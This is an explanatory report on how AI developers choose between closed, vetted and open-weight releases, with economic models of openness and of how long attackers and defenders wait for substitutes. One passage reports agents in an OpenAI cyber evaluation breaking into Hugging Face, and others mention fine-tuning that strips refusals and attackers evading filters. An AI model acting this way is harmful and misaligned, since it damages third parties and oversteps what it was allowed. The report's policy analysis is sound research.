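# How AI developers' release and access decisions affect competitors and misuse

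## Forms of model release and the people they affect

A release policy is an AI developer's decision about who may use a model it has trained, in what form, when, and under what conditions. This report covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights (or parameters), which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

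The form of release matters because the same capability can often be used to protect people or to harm them. In tests, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Firefox's engineers need such a list to fix the browser, but a criminal could use it to break into its users' computers. OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved. A wider release would have given more defenders and more criminals access to it.

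### From internal use to open weights

Access to models comes in degrees, although public debate tends to sort them into "open" and "closed". Developers lose control over a model as access widens, and they lose by far the most when its weights become public.

The narrowest form is internal use, in which only the developer's own staff and automated systems run the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give DeepMind's Chinchilla as an example. The developer can log every request, retrain the model or delete it. Internal use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website is the main repository for open models. OpenAI investigated and attributed the break-in mainly to an internal-only research model with reduced safeguards, according to Commey's *Who Does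 Withholding Delay?* (2026). Anthropic has since begun to restrict internal use, and will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A developer may next give access to selected partners, which are organisations it has chosen. Google began this way with its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026. Its Fairwind programme vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see what each partner is doing and end any partner's access, though it relies on partners to keep the contract. Some partners are defenders, people who find and repair weaknesses in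 software and other systems. If they get the model before the public does, the period in between is called a defender-first window. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, built around its Mythos model, is an example.

Vetted user tiers are wider than partner programmes, since any organisation may apply and the developer admits those that pass a check. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is sold only to some customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), these are organisations that pass Anthropic's Cyber or Life Sciences verification programmes and enterprise customers who use the model through Claude Security. A developer can move customers between such tiers, or change the boundary between the tiers, without training a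 new model. In both forms of restricted release, partner programmes and vetted tiers, the developer usually selects the customers, but in June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

With public hosted access, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, either in an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use and shut the system down. Developers use these powers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests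 than its predecessor. In June 2026, the company took two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals.

This control has gaps. A provider can see which account sent a request but not who is using the account, and Commey notes that an attacker may buy access through an intermediary or find a way around the filters. The provider also cannot take back what the model has already produced, so a customer who learned of a software flaw still knows about it after the account closes. The control has disadvantages for legitimate users too, because the provider may be able to read what they type and can raise the price, refuse a request or withdraw a model they have built a product on.

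Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still alter it cheaply. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The paper cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards this way.

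Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses every power on Zhang's list. It can issue a corrected version if it discovers a flaw, but as Seger and colleagues observe, it cannot make anyone install it, and malicious users have reason to keep the old one. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, although the licences expressly prohibited such use. A developer therefore has to do any checks before publication. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might before publishing them in August 2025, to see what they could be made to do. Many users, however, want a model that its developer cannot control. A hospital or a bank can keep confidential data on its own machines, inspect how the model behaves, and know that no supplier can switch it off.

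### Who gains and who loses

Rival developers learn from a release what is possible and what customers will pay for, and open weights give them a finished model to build on. Customers gain a tool and may become dependent on its supplier. Governments buy and regulate models, and they also worry about which other governments have them. The people who defend computer systems against misuse include well-staffed security teams at large firms, volunteers who maintain free software, and small organisations with hardly any security staff.

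Restricting access to a model affects some attackers much more than others. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunistic ones. A well-resourced attacker who cannot get the model from its developer may steal the weights, train another model on its outputs, or use a comparable foreign release. Any of these is a substitute if it is good enough for the attacker's purpose. Low-skill attackers rarely have a substitute, and their number grows as public access becomes cheaper and easier. Not all attackers fit neatly into one of these groups, and Zhang proposes profiling them by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Such profiles would distinguish the threat from a well-funded group that lacks a biologist from the threat posed by a biologist working alone without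 funding.

A hypothetical case shows how one release decision can affect these groups differently. A developer trains a model that finds exploitable flaws in the software that controls water pumps. A large city's water company has a security team and is on the developer's partner list. A small town runs the same pumps with one part-time technician and is not on the list. A hostile intelligence service expects to have an equivalent model in three months. A gang of extortionists has no programmers and will get such a model only if somebody publishes one.

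If the developer serves only its partners, the city repairs its pumps and the gang gets nothing. The intelligence service waits three months, then finds the town's pumps as vulnerable as before. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the intelligence service gains only three months, but the town's technician and the gang can both start looking for flaws that afternoon. Restriction therefore protects the town from the gang but not from the intelligence service, while publication gives it a chance against both if its technician works faster than they do. A rival developer would much prefer publication, since it could sell a service built on the free weights. The government may prefer restriction, because it would then have a company it could order to stop.

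Small changes to the story would change the answer. If the intelligence service needed three years, restriction would gain far more time. If the city's team reported the flaws to the pump manufacturer, and the town's technician installed the manufacturer's repair, the town would be safe without using the model.

### Announcement, hosted access and publication

A developer can announce a model, let people use it and publish its weights on three different dates. An announcement alone shows rivals that a capability is achievable, and it can alarm officials. According to O'Brien, concern in the US government has been growing since Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Hosted access lets customers use the model and competitors measure it. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control. Commey recommends recording a fourth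 date, when a particular kind of user can actually run the model, and gives the following intervals for five releases.

| Model | Developer | Announced | From announcement to published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | OpenAI | 2019 | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | same day |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | same day |
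| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 11 days |

Commey chose these five to illustrate different paths, so they don't show how common each path is. GPT-2 is the standard example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in planned steps, by model size, user group or date. The Chinese company Moonshot AI moved faster with Kimi K3. It opened hosted access on 16 July, the day it announced the model, and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, K3 was available only as a hosted model, and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights.

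Users also wait for access to models that stay on their developers' servers. Google took about two weeks to open Argon to paying API customers and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and left free users out, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months.

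Published weights may be useless to someone who lacks the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, or thirty-five times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. One such processor is enough to run the larger gpt-oss model. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) working as a single unit. A national laboratory might assemble that, but a small hospital would have to rent K3 from a company that hosts it. The hospital would then have to send its data to that company, and keeping data in-house is one of the main reasons to want open weights. Smaller models partly solve this problem. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek published six reduced versions alongside R1. The hardware requirement also holds back low-skill attackers, at least until someone offers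 K3 as a service without vetting its users.

### Developers' policies at the start of December 2026

The strongest American models are now hosted products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November 2026. According to TecAdmin, all of them are available only through the servers of the developer or its cloud partners, and their weights cannot be downloaded. PYMNTS reported that month that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 65. Anthropic reserves another model, Mythos 5.2, for vetted customers, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber.

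Chinese developers differ in how they release models. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November only as a hosted model. Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model the same month, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Meta released Llama 3.1 for free in 2024. In November, it released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks, priced at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

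On 30 November Amodei published an essay announcing two delays at Anthropic. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models, which Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes to safeguards too weak to prevent potential misuse. It has also delayed training, moving the start of work on its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then with its progress on safety and security. Neither delay takes existing models off the market, and Anthropic has said that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

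## Why developers open or close their models

Training a model costs the same whether its developer sells access or gives the weights away. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, while Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max on its own servers after publishing the weights of earlier Qwen models. Both decisions could make commercial sense, because publishing the weights increases some sources of income from a model and reduces others.

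### How each choice makes money

Closed access earns the developer money directly. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) lists fees for each token sent through the API, subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT Plus, and charges for tuning a model on a customer's own data. The developer can also see what customers ask for and where the model fails them, which helps it plan the next version. Closed access also helps it keep customers, since nobody else can offer the same model at a lower price. Once the developer publishes the model, any cloud company can run it, and users pay something closer to the cost of computing than to a price the developer picks.

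Developers make money from open weights indirectly, and their first aim is usually adoption. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026. Programmers who have learned to use one family of models and built tools for it tend to stay with it, so a popular free model can become a standard. Its developer can then sell related products or services, as Alibaba does by charging companies to run Qwen in its cloud.

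A free model can also force a rival to lower its prices. If the free model does a job adequately, few customers will pay much for a closed model that does it slightly better. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing can withstand this drop in prices, but one that relies on model fees would lose revenue. It is less clear how the rival will respond. In *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued that this depends on how a closed developer's revenue varies with its lead over the best free model. If revenue is proportional to the lead, a better free model costs the developer money but leaves the reward for each further improvement unchanged. If the first small lead is worth the most, the developer has reason to stay only slightly ahead of the free model.

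In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls commercially motivated release "strategic market openness" and expects it to last because it is driven by competition for technological leadership. The public arguments for openness are usually about customers. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. That may well be true, but the cloud firms also have a commercial interest in openness because they sell the computing that free models run on.

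### A model of fees, openness and customer retention

Xu and colleagues ask when a developer gains more by helping its customers than it loses by helping a competitor. The November 2026 version of their model has three companies. An incumbent developer supplies an AI model. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, pays a fee for each unit of use and adapts the AI model into an application. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the deployer picks one of the two.

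In period 1, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η₁. Openness covers anything that makes adaptation easier, including weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into its application, at a cost of cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant. More openness lowers this cost, so the deployer builds a better application, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more fees.

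By period 2, the deployer has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which makes further work on that model cheaper. This saving grows with use at a rate k. But the incumbent's disclosures, such as its configurations and tools, also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. Both developers charge the low fee and open fully in period 2, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if its experience with the incumbent's model saves it at least as much as the incumbent's disclosures would save it on the entrant's (kQ₁ ≥ η₁).

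Xu and colleagues call the learning effect a data flywheel. Using the model improves the deployer's skill with it, so the application becomes cheaper to improve and gets better in period 2. The base model's quality stays fixed, although "data flywheel" often means that usage data improve the model itself.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on k. The table below applies the paper's formulas to its example values: revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

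| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Supplier in period 2 | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent | 9.49 |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens fully and charges the high fee until the deployer leaves. At k = 0.20, the deployer is worth keeping, but the incumbent would still lose it by opening fully, because the deployer's experience would count for 0.20 × 3.13, or about 0.63, against disclosures of 1.5. The incumbent therefore cuts openness to 0.33, where experience and disclosures count equally. Use falls by almost half, but the fees from period 2 slightly more than make up for it. At k = 0.26,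 a low fee becomes worthwhile because it increases use, and therefore learning, enough that the incumbent can open almost fully and still keep the deployer.

Openness therefore falls and then rises as customers become more attached to a model. A developer may be very open because it has given up on keeping its customers or because it is confident it will keep them. Observers can't tell which from the public weights alone, though the price of the developer's hosted service is a clue.

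The pattern depends on several assumptions. The deployer's experience must be of little use with another model. When Xu and colleagues let that experience transfer, the deployer became harder for the incumbent to keep, and the Dominate strategy could disappear. The disclosures that help the incumbent's customers must also help the entrant. The rival models must be similar in capability, since a developer with a far better model could keep its customers whatever it disclosed. The deployer must consider only its current profit, so it never avoids the incumbent for fear of being locked in later. Finally, k must be known, and without measuring it nobody can tell which row of the table describes a real company. Xu and colleagues propose measuring it by giving new tasks to teams with different amounts of experience with a model.

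### Leaders, laggards and weak models

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) describes a winner-takes-all race, without customers or fees, in which each developer cares only about its lead over its best rival. A developer that opens its model makes some extra progress, because outsiders fix bugs and extend the model and the developer's good reputation attracts recruits. Its rivals also make progress, because they can study the release and build on it. The developer opens its model if it gains more than its best rival does.

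Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are behind have more reason to open their models than developers who are ahead. Suppose a leader has 100 points of progress, a follower has 90 and a laggard has 60, and opening a model earns any of them 5 points. If the leader opens and the follower gains 8, the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, so the leader stays closed. If the laggard opens, the leader learns little from its model and gains perhaps 2 points. The laggard's deficit shrinks from 40 points to 37, so it opens.

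The paper's conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that developers care only about their relative position. A developer that valued its own progress for its own sake would open its model whenever the community helped it at all, even if the follower gained more. The paper also assumes that the gains from different releases add up and that every developer knows all of them. It proves that, when openness is all or nothing, deciding whether a race has a stable outcome with at least one open developer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a race among a few developers, which standard software can solve. The practical obstacle is putting a number on what each developer would gain from every other developer's release, which the paper's model requires.

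Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar prediction without including any rivals in their analysis. A generalist has a base model with performance α₀ and chooses its openness, ω, from 0 to 1. A specialist then adapts the base model to a particular field. The two bargain over the generalist's share, δ, of the revenue, which equals the adapted model's performance. Because the generalist can charge less for an open model, it receives only δ(1 − ω) of the revenue, plus a gain in reputation that grows with openness.

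The specialist's best response is to raise performance by ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2, where c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. The base model's performance does not appear in this expression, so the same degree of openness leads to the same improvement whether the model is weak or strong. The generalist's loss from opening does depend on the base model, because it gives up part of its share of the whole revenue. A generalist with a strong model therefore tends to keep it closed, while one with a weak model partially opens it to attract a specialist. Qiu and colleagues see this pattern at Google, which publishes less capable models alongside its stronger closed ones. The result depends partly on their assumption that the cost of preparing an open release, including safety work, is proportional to the model's performance.

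The two accounts have opposite implications for a developer whose models improve more slowly than its rivals'. Under the race model, the developer has more reason to open its models because it is falling behind, but under Qiu and colleagues' model, it has more reason to close them because they are still improving in absolute terms.

Jamison and Yu tested some of these ideas by following 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counting the developers on Hugging Face who built on each one. They scored openness by the availability of the weights, the licence, the disclosure of data and design, and the ease of adapting and running the model. Models that were more open attracted more developers, but the effect was smaller for more capable models. They estimate that it turned negative above an intelligence score of about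 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median observation scored 0.17 and the best model 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest that few users can run the more capable models on their own hardware, which makes the freedom to do so less attractive.

They also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They infer that developers open their models for later returns, because users supply ideas, data and bug reports for the next model. An extra hundred developers was associated with a score about 0.05 higher in the next generation.

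This evidence is weaker than it looks. The link between users and the next model's quality is estimated from 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level. Jamison and Yu did not observe the costs of openness. They assumed that these costs rise near the technological frontier, then chose values that made their model reproduce the observed openness. A motive their model leaves out, such as cheapening a rival's product, could therefore show up as long-run value. Since the sample contains only open models, it cannot show why other developers stayed closed.

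### Meta's changes of policy

For several years, Meta was the main American example of a large company giving its models away. It first offered Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). By 2024, Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that year that "selling access to AI models isn’t our business model". Meta earned its money elsewhere and expected outside developers' work to improve its products.

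All the models above can explain why Meta opened Llama. Meta lost little fee income by doing so, was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and stood to gain from a community of developers. Its later releases are the test of these models. On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and an API, without downloadable weights. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for the US to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times's *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

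The simplest explanation for Muse Spark is that Meta's business changed. In November it was charging by the token for Muse Ember, so its 2024 argument no longer applied. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, the share of revenue Meta could expect from a closed model had risen from almost nothing. Under their model, a better base model could also be the reason. The race model would explain Muse Spark only if Meta had moved closer to the leader or begun to gain less from its outside community. Meta's choices alone do not show which of these happened.

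Muse Glimmer complicates any theory that assigns a company one level of openness. Meta, Google and OpenAI have each offered open and closed models at the same time. A company can attract developers with free models and charge for others, as long as the free ones do not take too many customers from the paid ones. None of the formal models above shows how a developer should divide its AI models between the two.

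### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, which press reports attributed to R1. If a strong model was available for free, investors had reason to doubt that American developers would earn back what they were spending on chips.

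At the start of 2025, OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. On 31 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not OpenAI's highest priority. On 31 March he said OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. He postponed it in June, and again in July to allow more safety tests. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it released GPT-5 only as a hosted product.

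The timing and Altman's remarks suggest that R1 influenced the decision, though they don't prove that OpenAI would have stayed closed without it. A plausible reason, based on the race model, is that once R1 was public, rivals had less to learn from an open OpenAI model, while OpenAI could still gain developers and reputation from releasing one. Keeping GPT-5 closed fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction for stronger models. The July delay is harder to explain commercially. Neither Mladenovic and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues include misuse in a developer's payoff. Qiu and colleagues treat safety work as a cost that rises with openness, which could explain a delay but not how long it should last.

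### Prices, market shares and bond yields

Open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of equal measured intelligence, according to two 2025 papers that Björkegren cites, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer and colleagues and *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* by Nagle and Yue. Customers who choose the closed model therefore pay between three and ten times as much. Some of that premium may pay for reliability or support that intelligence tests don't measure, and some may come from the kind of attachment Xu and colleagues describe.

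Demirer and colleagues also found that the market shares of open and closed models in one online marketplace change with their relative prices and capabilities. At least some customers there switch between the two, so open models put pressure on closed developers. The finding may not apply to a large company that has spent a year fitting one supplier's model into its software. They also report that, since 2023, open models and the organisations making them have grown in number faster than closed models and their makers.

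Björkegren looked for a much broader effect, in the market for US government debt. He tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

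A second method, which accounts for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields, gave slightly larger estimates for 30-year bonds. Their yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. In Björkegren's checks, the gap between the two groups was more robust than the rise around open releases. He found no comparable difference when he grouped releases by performance or by distance from the best model at the time, or when he grouped open releases by whether a Chinese laboratory had made them.

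Investors may therefore expect different economic consequences from open and closed progress, but Björkegren does not claim to know which ones. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer, or expect a catastrophe, because both give them less reason to save. He also raises the possibility that open models lead many more companies to borrow to build their own systems.

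The releases may also not have caused the movements in yields. To conclude that they did, we must assume that their dates are unrelated to anything else that moved yields, and Björkegren warns that the sample is small. The 47 windows of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, about twice as many as the period contains, so an average day falls into two windows. The windows for gpt-oss, an open release, and GPT-5, a closed one, coincide except for two days at either end. The second method can separate the effects of such releases only by assuming that the combined effect is the sum of the individual ones.

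Share prices would be better evidence of developers' own incentives, but the results are too noisy to use. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and those for Google and Amazon reversed slightly once Björkegren included later releases.

### When the developer's choice is wrong for society

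A developer weighs its own profit, but a release also affects people who neither pay the developer nor receive anything from it. Commey writes the developer's objective as profit minus a fraction, χ, of the harm a release causes. The fraction is small if the developer rarely has to compensate victims. The objective includes benefits to outsiders only if the developer can charge for them.

The developer can then be too restrictive. Suppose that opening a model would cost it $20 million in profit, bring outsiders $50 million in benefits and cause $10 million of harm. Society would gain $20 million overall, but a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would lose $21 million, so it keeps the model closed. Commey notes that this would happen even if restriction did not improve security, because the developer would still earn income from controlling access.

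The race model leads to the same conclusion, although Mladenovic and colleagues state otherwise. They define social welfare as the total progress of all developers, and claim that a stable outcome maximises it when each developer opens only if its own gain is at least as large as its best rival's. That does not follow from their definition, because in the three-developer example the leader stays closed even though its release would add at least 13 points to total progress (5 for itself and 8 for the follower).

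Xu and colleagues show that a government that responds by requiring openness can reduce total welfare, which they call an openness trap. The incumbent in the last row of their table charges a low fee because it expects to keep its customer. If the law forces it to open fully, it will lose the customer anyway, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in period 1 drops from 5.42 to 3.13. The entrant's model becomes easier to adapt in period 2, but not by enough to compensate, and total welfare falls by about 3%.

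With these values, however, the trap exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper end of the range the paper analyses. At k = 0.25, the same law would raise welfare. Subsidies carry a similar risk. Xu and colleagues find that paying deployers to use AI can lead an incumbent to reduce openness and raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

A developer can also be too open. Commey gives the examples of releases that win users, establish a technical standard or reduce the value of a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Suppose that opening a model would earn the developer $20 million, bring outsiders $10 million in benefits and cause $60 million of harm. Society would lose $30 million overall, but the developer would bear only $6 million of the harm. It would still gain $14 million, so it would open the model.

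Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would prevent this second release, because the developer would then lose $40 million by opening the model. It would not bring about the first release, because the developer would still ignore the benefits to other people and its loss from opening the model would rise from $21 million to $30 million.

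## Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model prevents misuse only by people who have no adequate substitute for it. In the water-pump example, restriction stopped the extortionists but delayed the intelligence service by only three months. By the same reasoning, the $60 million of harm in the last example should include only harm that attackers could not have done with other tools.

### Risk compared with what

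In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) used the episode in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, or if they lack the skill or money to apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between these groups, able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs between parts of a release. A scientific insight helps strong research teams that had nearly found it, while published weights help people who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

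Defenders also need a fix and a way to distribute it. They usually have both for software flaws, since a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. For many misuses of AI, they lack one or both. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out its benefits to science and the economy.

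That conclusion applies less clearly to the models now at issue. Software companies can repair the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber finds, so it is closer to the software case than to the telephone fraud. But a repair protects nobody until someone installs it, and in the small town that is the part-time technician's job.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the additional risk of intentional misuse they create relative to closed models, existing technology or another stated baseline. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of additional risk, asks how easily defences could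 adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

Using this procedure in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully. But they judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them on an ordinary laptop, and had already caused documented harm.

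The cybersecurity judgement relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but needs rechecking now that one model can find 81 serious flaws in a browser. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their procedure cannot account for unknown kinds of misuse or determine how much risk the benefits of openness would justify.

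OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, concluded that the release added little risk. Even a version that OpenAI had trained for harmful uses was, on average, less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well. In cybersecurity, every model they evaluated was well below High.

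Wallace and colleagues call their estimates noisy, and they were assessing a release that their own employer had already announced. They recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small increases add up. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet after ten releases attackers have a model that is 30 points better.

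Shevlane and Dafoe would go further and have researchers disregard any argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to share responsibility, but it does not predict what one developer's decision will change. If a rival will publish an equivalent model next month, withholding this one delays attackers by a month.

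### How long attackers and defenders wait

Commey's model predicts these delays. It compares sophisticated attackers with distributed defenders, such as volunteer maintainers and small organisations that aren't on any developer's partner list. When a developer restricts access, each group gets an adequate substitute after a random wait. While a group is waiting, its chance of getting one in the next week stays the same, however long it has already waited.

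The group's rate, λ, measures how quickly it finds a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that the group has a substitute by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). If the group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. An attacker with a rate of 0.2 per year for theft and 0.5 for a rival's release has a total rate of 0.7, or an average wait of 1.43 years.

The next step is to work out how much access each group has under restriction. The model gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35. Access at time t counts for exp(−ρt), so a year from now it counts for about 70% as much as it does today. A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it forever has discounted access of exp(−ρT)/ρ. The average of exp(−ρT) over all possible waiting times is λ/(λ + ρ), which gives

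A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

In Commey's baseline, attackers gain access at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at a rate of 0.70. Under restriction, attackers have 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 years of discounted access, and defenders have 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Restriction therefore takes 0.77 years of discounted access from the attackers it is meant to stop and slightly more, 0.95 years, from the defenders it is meant to protect.

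A regulator may prefer to know how much difference a release makes by a particular date. If the model gives a group a capability worth q, release raises the group's chance of having that capability at time t from 1 − exp(−λt) to certainty. It therefore adds

q · exp(−λt).

After one year, with q equal to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for attackers and 0.50 for defenders. After three years it adds only 0.06 and 0.12, because most attackers and defenders would have found a substitute by then.

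Commey also gives a counterexample in which attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders a rate of 1.5. This might describe a criminal group with no technical contacts, facing defenders who can easily license a rival's product. The table compares the two cases, with a discount rate of 0.35 and q = 1 in both.

| | Baseline: attackers | Baseline: defenders | Counterexample: attackers | Counterexample: defenders |
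|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Average wait, in years | 1.05 | 1.43 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Discounted access under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 2.32 |
| Discounted access lost to restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| Capability that release adds after one year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

In the counterexample, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'. The same equations therefore support either restriction or release, depending on whether attackers or defenders find substitutes faster.

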